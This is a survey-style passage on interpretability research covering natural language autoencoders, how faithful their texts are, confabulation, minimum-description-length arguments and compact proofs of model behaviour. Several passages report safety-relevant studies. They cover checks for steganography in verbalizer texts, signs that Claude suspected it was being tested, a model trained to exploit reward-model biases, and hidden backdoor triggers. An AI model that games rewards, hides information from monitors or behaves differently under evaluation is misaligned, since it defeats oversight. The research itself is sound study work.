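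Anthropic released its code and several trained NLAs for open models, and other people have since trained their own. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, a page by ceselder on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes one of these. *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another run on the same model.

| Who trained the NLA | Model | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after |
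|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| ceselder | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.185 | 0.413 |

ceselder's result, reached after 800 steps, is good evidence that the method works outside Anthropic. The other run shows how much depends on the details of training, since it reached only about half the FVE on the same model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also credit another researcher, Chalnev, with arriving independently at nearly the same design.

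A text with a higher FVE isn't always more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether someone with only the text could recover known facts about the passage or the model's behaviour. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models throughout training, yet did best on four of the five tests. The models differ in other ways, so this is only a loose comparison. Within the Opus NLA alone, accuracy on one test rose only from 83% to 86% during reinforcement learning, so most of what that test measures was already in the text after the warm start.

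### One vector at one position

An NLA's FVE and a neuron label's simulation score measure different things. An NLA with an FVE of 0.7 therefore does not necessarily beat the best neuron labels, even though a label with a simulation score of 0.8 explains only 64% of the variance in its neuron's activations.

| | Label for a feature | NLA text |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | One feature on every input | Every number at one layer, on one token |
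| When the model writes it | Once, before the test | Again for each vector, with the vector in front of it |
| What the predictor gets | The label and a new passage | Only the text |
| Training for the predictor | None on this feature | Trained on this verbalizer's texts |
| Score | Correlation across tokens | FVE across whole vectors, without rescaling |

The NLA has an advantage because its verbalizer is given the activation to be reconstructed, whereas the explainer has to find a rule that will hold for passages it hasn't seen. But the simulator can read the passage and the reconstructor can't, which favours the label.

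For Zhang and Wang's imaginary feature, "mentions of Socrates" is a prediction about every text. An NLA text for the token "Socrates" in one sentence might describe a passage on Greek philosophy that has just named a philosopher, but it wouldn't help predict what the feature does on "Los Angeles".

The lengths aren't comparable either. A researcher writes a feature's label once and can use it on any number of tokens. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every token it explains, so explaining every token of a 1,000-token passage at one layer would take about half a million tokens.

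A fairer comparison would compute one autoencoder feature's activation from the rebuilt vector for each of many tokens, then correlate these activations with the true ones. This would give the NLA a simulation score for the feature. It would still compare a single sentence with a new, much longer text for every token, but both scores would measure the same quantity.

### What happens when the text gets shorter

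To test whether the verbalizer's choice or order of words carried hidden information, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote its texts in several ways and gave the new versions to the reconstructor. Atkinson and Feucht raised the same concern about steganography in labels.

| Change to the text | Effect on FVE |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Small drop |
| Same points in a different order | Small drop |
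| Translation into French | Small drop |
| Rewriting for coherence, which removes contradictory claims | Substantial drop |
| Summary of two or three sentences | Substantial drop |

A code hidden in the exact wording would be unlikely to survive translation into French, so the information seems to be in the text's meaning, at least to a language model. The gap between original and paraphrased texts also didn't widen during training.

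The summary test is the closest of these tests to an experiment on length, because it uses the same reconstructor to score a long and a short description of the same vector. But summarizing several paragraphs removes content as well as shortening the text, and the drop in FVE shows that the reconstructor was using something the summary omitted. Two or three sentences written to keep the information the reconstructor uses might have scored much better.

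*some observations about nla explanations*, another LessWrong post, examined 40,000 texts from the NLA for Gemma 3 12B. Nearly all of them have three parts of one or two sentences each. The first describes the kind of document, the second quotes and explains nearby words, and the third describes the token that the vector came from. Deleting only the third part harmed the reconstruction much more than deleting both of the others, which did little harm.

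Measured by squared error, most of the useful content is in a sentence or two about the current token, which a reader who has the passage can already see. The earlier parts, on the document and its context, are more likely to tell the reader something new, but they add little to the score. This may also be part of why summaries do so badly, since someone summarizing the text would naturally keep the topic and drop the remark about the last token.

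*nla explanations can be shortened without harming* reports a more direct experiment on length, in which several NLAs were trained on Qwen3-8B with a small amount subtracted from the reward for every token the verbalizer wrote. An extra phrase therefore raises the reward only if it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty. With a penalty of 0.002 per token, the texts became about 40% shorter, with what the paper calls a fairly small hit to FVE.

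This design is better than summarizing finished texts, because the verbalizer can choose what to cut and the reconstructor can adapt to shorter texts. This result suggests that a good part of an ordinary NLA text is padding. The result doesn't contradict the summary test, which may have cut the texts much further.

The same post suggests passing only the first K tokens to the reconstructor, with K chosen at random, so that the verbalizer puts the important things first. *NLA v3*, an online demonstration for Qwen2.5-7B, uses an NLA trained this way, with random cut-offs between 1 and 120 tokens. The NLA writes lines in order of importance, and the demonstration shows the FVE for the first line alone, the first two, and so on. This gives a curve of fidelity against length, which the experiments on features mostly lack. The demonstration draws the curve for one token at a time, so finding a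 typical rate of diminishing returns would require averaging over many tokens.

### False claims and worse writing

The texts contain many plainly false statements about the passage. In one example, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The verbalizer's text quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

To study errors in the Opus NLA's descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran it on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the output into claims and check each against the passage. The checker makes some mistakes. Claims about the theme were true more often than claims about names or details. For example, given a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA got the subject right but cited a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage doesn't mention.

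The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training, while the FVE rose. *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* argues that this is expected, because the reward depends only on whether the reconstructor can decode the text. It cites a test in which a language model wrote descriptions from the passage without receiving the vector. The reconstructor did about as well with those descriptions as with the verbalizer's. If that result holds up, a high FVE isn't evidence that the verbalizer has read anything from the vector that the passage doesn't already contain.

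A false detail can help the reconstructor if it is related to the right topic. For example, the name of the wrong Korean king still points to Korean history. Results from deleting individual claims support this reading. Removing true claims hurt the reconstruction most, and removing false but related claims hurt it more than removing unrelated ones. This pattern holds only on average, so the reconstructor can't reliably show whether a given claim is true.

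Repetition is another check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and found that claims that recurred from token to token were more likely to be true. This helps, but it means reading ten texts of about 500 tokens each, or some 5,000 tokens, for one description. Anthropic says in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for a general audience, that its researchers read the texts for themes rather than for single claims. If only the themes are reliable, the usable part of a 500-token text is much shorter than 500 tokens.

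Writing quality also fell steadily during training, which isn't surprising, because the reward doesn't measure it. Some of the decline may be avoidable. The main experiments used a logarithm of the error as the reward. In informal trials without the logarithm, training was slower but the writing was much better at the same FVE.

Contradictions may be harder to remove, since rewriting the texts for coherence lowered the FVE substantially. This may be because the model under study still represents more than one possible continuation. A text that predicts two different endings for a poem is confusing, but it might describe that state more accurately than a text that predicts only one.

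### Whether the text adds anything to the passage

If the verbalizer only restates the passage, a reader could read the passage instead. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this text inversion and describes it as the usual objection to methods of this kind. The paper tests the objection on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Three of these models, made from the same base model, received the same text. The verbalizer gave a different answer for each, so it must have been using the activations.

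*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) retrained the NLA on Qwen3-8B and looked for facts that a passage contains only implicitly, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B about these facts in 32 phrasings, giving it either the passage or the NLA's texts for four to eight randomly chosen tokens. With almost every phrasing, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately when given the NLA's texts. The texts therefore made explicit something that the model had computed from the passage but couldn't reliably report when asked.

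Anthropic's strongest check on individual statements is to edit them. In the couplet about the carrot, the NLA text for the end of the opening line predicted a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that text. They then rebuilt one vector from the original text and one from the edited text, and added the difference to Opus's activations. At a high enough strength, Opus stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually ended on "mouse" or "house", although only about half the attempts succeeded and some of the lines made little sense.

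This shows that the words have some connection to what the model does next, but it is a weaker test than the substitutions in the previous section. When the researchers replaced the whole vector with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus's rhyme didn't change. The same replacement did change the rhyme in Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had found rhyme planning.

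Statements about what a model has noticed or suspects are harder to check because there is no passage to compare them with. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the NLA texts suggested in 16% of cases that Claude thought it was being tested, though it never wrote this. In ordinary conversations, the figure was under 1%. When the researchers rewrote prompts from eleven evaluations to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven. These results are consistent with the statements being right on average, but they can't confirm any individual statement.

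Free text can also express ideas for which a sparse autoencoder has no feature. Anthropic trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was that reward models favoured recipes containing chocolate. Another language model then tried to find the cause of the odd behaviour. It had no access to the training data, and it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the NLA and in under 3% without it. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of reward-model bias.

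These success rates are still low, and the verbalizer had an advantage. It started as a copy of the altered model, so it could have drawn on the same knowledge in its own weights instead of reading it from the vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a verbalizer is a whole language model and can infer things the activation doesn't encode.

Other information may never appear in the text. An NLA reads a single layer, and one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the altered Haiku didn't mention reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suspect that a model may be unable to put some information into words. Their example is a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which might be unable to describe the trigger even though researchers could detect it by other means. A longer text wouldn't help with such information, and it isn't known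 how common it is.

Compute also limits the method. The run on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Even with a trained NLA, explaining every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

### Verbalizers for single features

An NLA can also be tried on a single autoencoder feature, because the feature's direction has as many numbers as an activation vector and so fits into the verbalizer's prompt. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on Neuronpedia's blog, Lin and Chanin (2026) fed such directions to the verbalizer for Gemma 3 27B. The verbalizer's text sometimes matched the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and sometimes it also matched the feature's ordinary label.

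It's a little surprising that this works for single directions, because the verbalizer trained on whole activation vectors, which are sums of many directions and always belong to a token in a passage. A single direction has no token or passage. Lin and Chanin call their test "super unscientific" and ask for someone to do it properly. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* gives some indirect support. It fed differences between activation vectors to a verbalizer and found that the resulting texts combined in sensible ways on word analogies, so verbalizers apparently work on at least some vectors that aren't whole activations.

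The reconstructor is less useful for descriptions of single features. Lin and Chanin gave it a feature's ordinary label and compared the resulting vector with the feature's direction, and the two almost always matched very badly. They suspect a conceptual error, perhaps because the reconstructor produces whole activation vectors rather than single directions. A text about a single feature therefore can't be scored as NLA texts are, by reconstructing a vector from the text and comparing it with the original. Comparing the verbalizer's text with the feature's label worked somewhat better, especially when they used only the last paragraph, but this measures only agreement between the text and the label.

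*SAEVerbalizer* trains a model specifically for single features. The researchers take a Gemma 3 model and add the feature's direction to its activations partway through a fixed prompt:

h′ = h + α n v

Here h is the activation vector at one token of the prompt, v is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, n is the average length of the vectors being changed, and α is the strength of the change, usually 0.2. Only the later layers are then trained to produce the feature's Neuronpedia label. The model is given no examples of the feature's activity.

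They tested it on features it hadn't trained on, and a language model judged whether the new label agreed with Neuronpedia's. These are the results for the 27-billion-parameter model:

| Labelled features used in training | Features with acceptable labels | Features with the best labels | Low-numbered features with the best labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% | 41.3% | 74.0% |
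| 48,000 | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |

(The training of these autoencoders gives low-numbered features priority in rebuilding the activation vector.)

Most of the ability came from the first 1,500 examples. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* also found that such training needs little data. With 0.8% of the data, its models did about as well as a method that copies the label of the most similar known feature. They were better at explaining models similar to themselves than less similar ones.

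The agreement rates are probably better than they would be for features in general. The researchers chose test features whose most strongly activating texts share a coherent pattern and whose Neuronpedia label fits that pattern. That filter would often exclude polysemantic features, which should benefit most from a longer description.

*SAEVerbalizer* also learns label length from Neuronpedia's labels, so its own are a few words long. When the researchers injected two directions at once, one for rivers and one for overflowing, it wrote "river overflow". This is a good summary of two features active together, but a polysemantic feature that responded to rivers in some texts and to overflowing in others could get the same label. The label would then describe hardly any of the texts that activate the feature.

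Training a model to write longer descriptions of features would require longer example descriptions or a reward for predicting activations. But longer descriptions aren't always better, even for the features discussed here. Neuronpedia labels one of them "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while *SAEVerbalizer* describes it as "forever". In the texts that activate this feature most, the token with the highest activation is always "forever".

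## When a description is shorter than the network it describes

"Forever" is a shorter label than "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and fits its feature better, so choosing between them is easy. The choice is harder when the longer description predicts better, because a researcher then has to weigh extra words against fewer mistakes. The minimum description length (MDL) principle measures both in bits and adds them up. *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (2021) credits the principle to Rissanen in 1978 and calls it a practical approximation of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data.

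### Bits for the description and bits for its mistakes

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the same text, and the sender wants to tell the receiver exactly which tokens activate a feature. The sender transmits a description and then corrects its mistakes. In the two-part form of MDL, which *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* sets out, the best description H is the one that minimizes

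L(H) + L(D | H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the description. L(D | H) is the number needed to state the data D, here the list of active tokens, to someone who already has the description. An added clause increases L(H), so it reduces the total, L(H) + L(D | H), only if it reduces L(D | H) by a larger amount.

Suppose the feature for Socrates and Los Angeles is active on 100 tokens in a text of one million. Of these, 60 mention Socrates, 39 mention Los Angeles and one mentions hemlock. Suppose also that each word of a description takes 12 bits, enough to pick one word out of 4,096, and each correction takes 20 bits, enough to point to one token in a million.

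| Description | Bits for the words | Corrections | Bits for corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| mentions of Socrates | 36 | 40 | 800 | 836 |
| mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles | 72 | 1 | 20 | 92 |
| mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles and hemlock | 96 | 0 | 0 | 96 |

Adding Los Angeles to the description takes 36 bits and saves 780 bits of corrections. Adding hemlock takes 24 bits and saves only 20, so leaving it out and correcting the one mistake gives a shorter total. In a text ten times as long, with the same proportions, hemlock would account for ten mistakes and about 230 bits of corrections, so the clause would be well worth including. The best length for a description therefore depends on how much text it covers as well as on the feature.

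Whether a description is shorter also depends on the code. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) points out that a two-part code can be set up in many ways. The choice can matter a lot, as it does for the earlier neuron that is active on 100 pixels, including some water and some buses. If the sender lists every mistake, adding "bus" to "water" removes 12 misses but creates 48 false alarms, so the clause makes the total message longer.

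The sender could instead state that the neuron is active on 20% of the pixels the description covers, and use that rate to encode them in fewer bits. With 20,000 pixels in total, "water OR bus" then needs about 59 fewer bits of corrections than "water" alone. Picking "bus" out of Mu and Andreas's 1,105 concepts takes only about 10 bits, so adding it now shortens the total message. "Bus" didn't help under the first code because that code treats a description as a yes-or-no rule, and the neuron is inactive on 80% of bus pixels. It helps under the second because that code uses the description to estimate how likely the neuron is to be active, and the neuron is active on 20% of bus pixels but well under 1% of the pixels that are neither bus nor water.

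*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* proves that universal codes exist, which come within a constant number of bits of any other two-part code on any data. This helps little with labels, because a label is only a few dozen bits long and the constant could easily be larger than that.

### The size of one layer

The same count is possible for a layer's weights once the number of bits per weight is chosen. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that this choice of precision affects the balance between the two parts of the code.

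Pythia-160M, the model in which Paulo and Belrose replaced one layer, has activation vectors of 768 numbers and 12 layers, according to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026). Each feed-forward layer has 3,072 neurons, four times the width of the vector. Leaving out the constants, which add little, the sizes are:

| | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 2 × 768 × 3,072 | 4.7 million |
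| Transcoder, W₁ | 32,768 × 768 | 25.2 million |
| Transcoder, W₂ | 32,768 × 768 | 25.2 million |
| Transcoder, bypass Wₛ | 768 × 768 | 0.6 million |
| Whole transcoder | | 51 million |

The transcoder is about eleven times as large as the layer it imitates, and the imitation isn't exact. When it is used to describe the layer's weights, both parts of the code are therefore longer than with the original weights, which need no corrections.

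The labels, which replace W₁, look better. At 20 words each, all 32,768 labels would come to about 655,000 words, or 8 million bits at 12 bits per word. The original layer takes 76 million bits at 16 bits per weight, so the labels are about a tenth of its size. They could grow to about 190 words each before they took as many bits as the layer.

But replacing the layer with labels still requires W₂ and the bypass, which together have more than five times as many weights as the original layer. It also requires Llama 3 8B, which has about 8 billion more weights, to turn the labels into predictions. The corrections would be long too, since the predictions did roughly as much harm as setting the layer's output to zero.

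Reading all the labels at 240 words a minute would take about 45 hours, and they cover one of the model's twelve layers. Paulo and Belrose didn't try the other eleven because they expected that rewriting every feed-forward layer at once would make the model unusable.

### Describing the network or what it does with its data

Researchers who favour sparse features agree that the dictionary is longer than the network. But they say the description should cover everything that happens when the data pass through the network, not just the network itself.

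That record is very long, because a single token passing through Pythia's layer involves 4.7 million multiplications. A description can therefore be longer than the network and still be much shorter than the record. Only 32 of the transcoder's features are active on any one token. Naming each takes 15 bits and giving its strength takes perhaps 7 more, for a total of 704 bits for all 32. Sending a vector of 768 numbers at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. To understand one token, a reader would need 32 labels, or about 640 words, and many of those labels would recur on other tokens.

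Training a smaller network might not make the description shorter. A smaller network that performs as well presumably does more computation per weight. Its weights would take fewer bits, but what it does with the data might be no simpler to describe.

One objection is that a useless dictionary can also make each case short to describe. If every data point has its own feature, exactly one feature is active for each, but the dictionary is just a lookup table with nothing in it to understand. A reply is that the table needs a new entry for every new data point, whereas good features can be recombined to describe new cases. This seems right, but it means that description length can't depend only on the active features and must also include the size of the dictionary.

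A harder objection concerns which descriptions to allow. If any computer program qualifies, the network's weights, the data, and an instruction to run the network on the data already form a very short description of the whole record. Sparse features are unlikely to be shorter. Excluding that program requires specifying which parts a description may use and what makes a part "active", and there is no agreed definition of either. The claim that sparse features are short may depend largely on how these are defined.

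Which object to describe depends partly on what the reader wants to know. A reader asking why the model produced one word needs only the few features active at the time, but a reader who wants to be sure that a layer never responds to a certain kind of input has to check the whole dictionary and its errors.

### Choosing an autoencoder by its description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, use description length to decide how many features an autoencoder should have. They treat the autoencoder as a way of sending activation vectors to a friend. The friend first receives a list of active features and their strengths for each token, and then the dictionary of directions needed to rebuild the vectors. Each list takes at most about

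L₀ × (B + log₂D) bits

where L₀ is the number of active features, B is the precision of each strength in bits, and D is the number of features in the dictionary. A larger dictionary usually lets the autoencoder use fewer features per token but makes each one longer to name. These are their three cases for GPT-2:

| What the friend receives for each token | Active features | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
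|---|---|---|---|
| Features from a typical autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| The activation vector itself | – | – | 5,376 |
| One entry from a table of every possible 128-token text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

The last figure is a correction. Ayonrinde and colleagues print 13,993 bits, which is 7 × 1,999, but their formula adds the two numbers. The autoencoder still gives the shortest description, although the lookup table is now shorter than the raw activations. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder has a slightly unfair advantage, because it recovers only 93% of the variance while the other two methods recover all of it.

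However, the table only has to cover the texts in the dataset, not every possible text. For a dataset of a billion tokens, it needs a billion entries, and picking one takes 30 bits, far fewer than 1,405. Judged by bits per token alone, the lookup table is much better.

Counting the dictionary reverses this result. The autoencoder's dictionary has 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million numbers, or 307 million bits at 16 bits each. The autoencoder saves 3,971 bits per token compared with sending the raw vector, so its total description, dictionary included, is shorter than the raw vectors after about 77,000 tokens. The lookup table's total never becomes shorter, because it adds a new vector for every token. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the dictionary out because its size is fixed while the data keep growing. That is reasonable for an ordinary autoencoder, but it omits the bits that rule out the lookup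 table.

Description length can also limit feature splitting, where a larger dictionary breaks one feature into many narrow ones, such as dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts. Suppose two concepts, A and B, are each present 10% of the time. An autoencoder can learn one feature for each, or it can learn three that never overlap: A alone, B alone, and both together. Splitting always lowers the average number of active features, so an autoencoder trained for sparsity tends to split. The number of bits depends on how often A and B occur together:

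| A and B occur together | Two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time (independent) | 0.938 bits | 0.954 bits |
| 8% of the time | 0.938 bits | 0.685 bits |

(Each feature with probability p costs −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average.)

The third feature is worth having only when the combination is common enough to justify its own name. People seem to name things similarly. English has the word "zebra" for a striped, horse-like animal but no word for a wet red bicycle.

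To test the principle, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders of different widths on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and compared the ones that had the same reconstruction error. The narrow autoencoders represented each image with many features that looked like small fragments or points. The widest used only a few features per image, which looked like whole digits memorized from the dataset. The autoencoder with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes, which can be reused in many digits.

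This result is encouraging because a person might describe a digit by its strokes. But the dataset is simple, and the evidence that strokes are easier to understand is the researchers' own impression of the features. Minimizing description length might lead to less familiar features in a language model, where nobody knows in advance what corresponds to a stroke.

Their bit count also leaves out verbal descriptions of the features. They treat the features themselves as the explanation and acknowledge that someone would still have to interpret each one. To make this possible, they require that a reader can understand each feature separately and add the results together. Otherwise, a reader of a 25,000-feature dictionary might have to consider 312 million pairs of features. This requirement is meant to help the reader, but it only restricts which codes are allowed, so the bit count doesn't measure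 whether a real reader could use the features.

### Dividing a model into parts

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, give the reader a term in the formula. They draw a model as boxes connected by wires, where each box computes something, and define the compositional description length as

bits for the wiring + bits for the contents of the boxes + bits for interpreting the contents

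The first two terms depend only on the model, while the third depends on how far the contents of the boxes are from concepts the reader already has. Unlike the two-part code, the formula has no term for mistakes. The researcher sets a limit on each box's error and looks for the shortest description within that limit.

One example is a small classifier that takes 64 numbers as input and identifies one of two animals and one of two colours. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each box or wire counts as 16.

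| Version | Boxes and wires | Weights | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large table of weights | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Separate outputs for animal and colour, with a shared intermediate step | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| The colour output reads only its own inputs | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The third version is the shortest and the easiest to explain, because a reader can study animals and colours separately. It is shorter than the second however many bits we count for each box or wire, because it has fewer weights and fewer parts. But if each box or wire took more than about 75 bits, the first version, a single table, would be the shortest, even though it doesn't show the division between animals and colours.

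Gauderis and colleagues prove that the shortest statement of the explanation takes no more bits than the compositional description length. Someone who has the model and the rule for interpreting its parts can work out the explanation, so the explanation needs no more bits than those two together. The model, in turn, needs no more bits than its parts and wiring. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so a researcher could find a much shorter way to write down the model while the shortest statement of the explanation stayed the same length.

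They also derive a test for rewriting a model. The new version is an improvement if it saves at least as many bits in wiring and contents as it adds in interpretation. Pythia's transcoder instead adds about 46 million weights, or about 740 million bits at 16 bits each. To be an improvement, it would have to save at least that many bits in interpretation. It might, since the original neurons are hard to interpret, but nobody has measured how many bits of interpretation either version needs.

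The paper offers a way to avoid measuring how hard a description is to interpret. A researcher can choose a code that gives the fewest bits to the kinds of model that people find easiest to interpret, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. Under such a code, shortening a description can't make it harder to interpret. But this assumes the researcher already knows what people find easy to interpret.

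Gauderis and colleagues draw on a conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system, although their theorems don't require it. They also concede that standard measures of complexity assume a reader with unlimited computing power, which people don't have.

### Proofs as descriptions

Another way to judge a description is by what it lets someone prove. Anyone can prove a small model's accuracy by running it on every possible input, but a researcher who understands how the model works should be able to give a shorter proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses the length of such a proof as a measure of the understanding behind it, and the accuracy it guarantees as a measure of how closely that understanding fits the model.

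Researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each has a single attention layer with one head and no feed-forward layer. The models are right 99.92% of the time on average, and they all work in much the same way. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time a number increases by one, so nearly all of it goes to the largest number, which the model then copies to the output.

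The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use this account to different degrees. The main ones give these averages:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also avoid checking every set of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

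(The operations and unexplained numbers are rounded to powers of two in the original.)

The second proof works because the model's structure guarantees that it will get an input right if it gets certain simpler inputs right. Using this fact makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points. An empty proof guarantees 0% accuracy.

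This is one of the few complete curves of fidelity against length, and it falls steeply at the short end. However, the curve depends on the proof technique and the model. Without a mathematical trick for adding two uneven quantities, the third proof guarantees only 34.9% in about the same number of operations. Proofs of a given length also tended to guarantee more for models that fit the simplified account of attention more closely. A low guarantee can therefore mean that the account is wrong, or that the researcher hasn't found the best way to use it.

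The last column gives the number of values still needed to describe the model's behaviour completely, if the structure assumed in the proof is correct. Each model has 8,320 weights, calculated from the sizes the researchers give, and the third proof leaves about that many values unexplained. The complete description is therefore hardly shorter than the network, even though the model is simple enough that its method can be described in two sentences.

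Small errors are the main obstacle to shorter proofs. A proof has to allow for the worst possible behavior in whatever it leaves unexplained. Gross and colleagues closely approximated each of four matrices that are multiplied together, but the worst possible combination of the four errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation a person could follow for why such errors don't build up in real networks.

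A short description can still be useful for prediction. A label may be right 95% of the time even if nobody can prove it. Scores based on samples of text measure how a description usually performs, but guaranteeing its performance takes a proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a tension between tightening the guarantee and shortening the proof, and says that a good explanation improves what is achievable on both together.

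### Extending the proofs to other networks

The first study left out feed-forward layers, the source of the labels in most of the experiments on language models. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied one such layer in a small transformer trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had worked out what the layer does by recording its output for every input. Yip and colleagues argue that such a record provides no understanding, because it is as long as the behaviour it describes.

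Their own description summarizes the layer's 512 neurons as approximating integrals. Each neuron responds to a wave with a particular frequency and phase, and its output phase is almost exactly twice its input phase. Neurons with the same frequency act like thin rectangles under a curve, and the sum of their areas approximates an integral proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), where a and b are the numbers to add, c is a possible answer and k is the frequency. The integral is largest when c is correct.

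This account let Yip and colleagues bound the layer's error without running the layer on every input. The calculation takes a number of steps proportional to the number of weights. They found the same structure in another 150 transformers. A short description works here, as it does for the curve detectors in InceptionV1, because many neurons follow one rule with different settings.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that combine permutations, such as two ways of reordering five objects. Two earlier groups had described different algorithms for these networks, but neither description led to a useful guarantee of accuracy. Wu and colleagues found structure that both groups had missed, and their account gives a proof that runs three times faster than trying every input.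 The proof guarantees at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. For the rest, the account may be incomplete, or the proof's bound may be too loose.

People wrote all these proofs by hand for small, specially trained models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to produce one automatically from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activation vectors of many layers from one shared set of features. The method adds up errors from layer to layer. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the total error was too large to guarantee anything about the whole model, but the method did give a meaningful limit for a single feed-forward layer.

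Much of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron, because their combined effect isn't the sum of their separate effects. The researchers penalized this when training the crosscoder. When they kept only the largest feature at each neuron, the model retained 63% of the performance recovered by the full crosscoder, compared with 10% without the penalty. Reading features one at a time would therefore be less misleading for the crosscoder trained with the penalty.

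*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches image networks for small sets of components that provably match the whole network over a continuous range of inputs. It also guarantees that the sets are minimal by several definitions. As with the proofs, though, a minimal set may still be hard for a person to understand.

### The concepts a reader already has

Counting every word as 12 bits assumes that the reader knows the words. "Days of the week" is a complete description for someone who knows the seven days, but someone who doesn't would need the list. Mu and Andreas's search could describe the neuron for vertical rails only by listing three objects, though two words would have been enough for a person who knows what a vertical rail is.

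A description's length in bits also doesn't measure how hard it is to read. A compressed file holds the same text as the original in fewer bits, but nobody can read it without unpacking it. Similarly, Ayonrinde and colleagues give common feature strengths short codes and rare ones long codes, which saves space but doesn't make the feature any clearer. A description that follows the order in which a person would naturally think about it may be worth a few extra bits.

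Proof length leaves out even more of what a reader needs. Gross and colleagues give each proof a written argument and a computation, but they count only the computation because the written argument is much shorter. A person can follow only the written argument, since even the third proof in the table takes two million operations to check. The written argument for running every input is one line long, while those for the short computations need several mathematical tricks and long appendices. A proof can therefore get harder to read as its counted length falls.

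The explanation by Wu and colleagues shows how much a reader's background can matter. A mathematician who knows representation theory can understand the main idea from a paragraph. Anyone else first has to learn what an irreducible representation is, and the paper refers them to textbooks. Compositional description length includes a term for this difference, but Gauderis and colleagues don't calculate it for any reader, which would require tests with people.

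## Experiments on people who read longer explanations

Researchers can measure how hard a description is to use by timing people as they use it. The most direct experiments of this kind tested sets of written rules rather than descriptions of features. Longer rules made people slower and less satisfied, but had little effect on their accuracy when they could take their time.

### Rules about aliens

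In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) recruited 600 people online and told them that a computer had worked out what various aliens like to eat. Each question gave an alien's circumstances, a recommended meal, and a set of rules linking circumstances to foods. Participants had to decide whether the meal fitted the rules. A second version used medicines and symptoms instead of meals. Participants had no prior knowledge of the aliens, so they had to rely on the rules.

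In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues ran a larger version with 900 people and added two tasks. In one, people chose a meal themselves, and in the other, they decided whether the answer would change if one of the circumstances changed.

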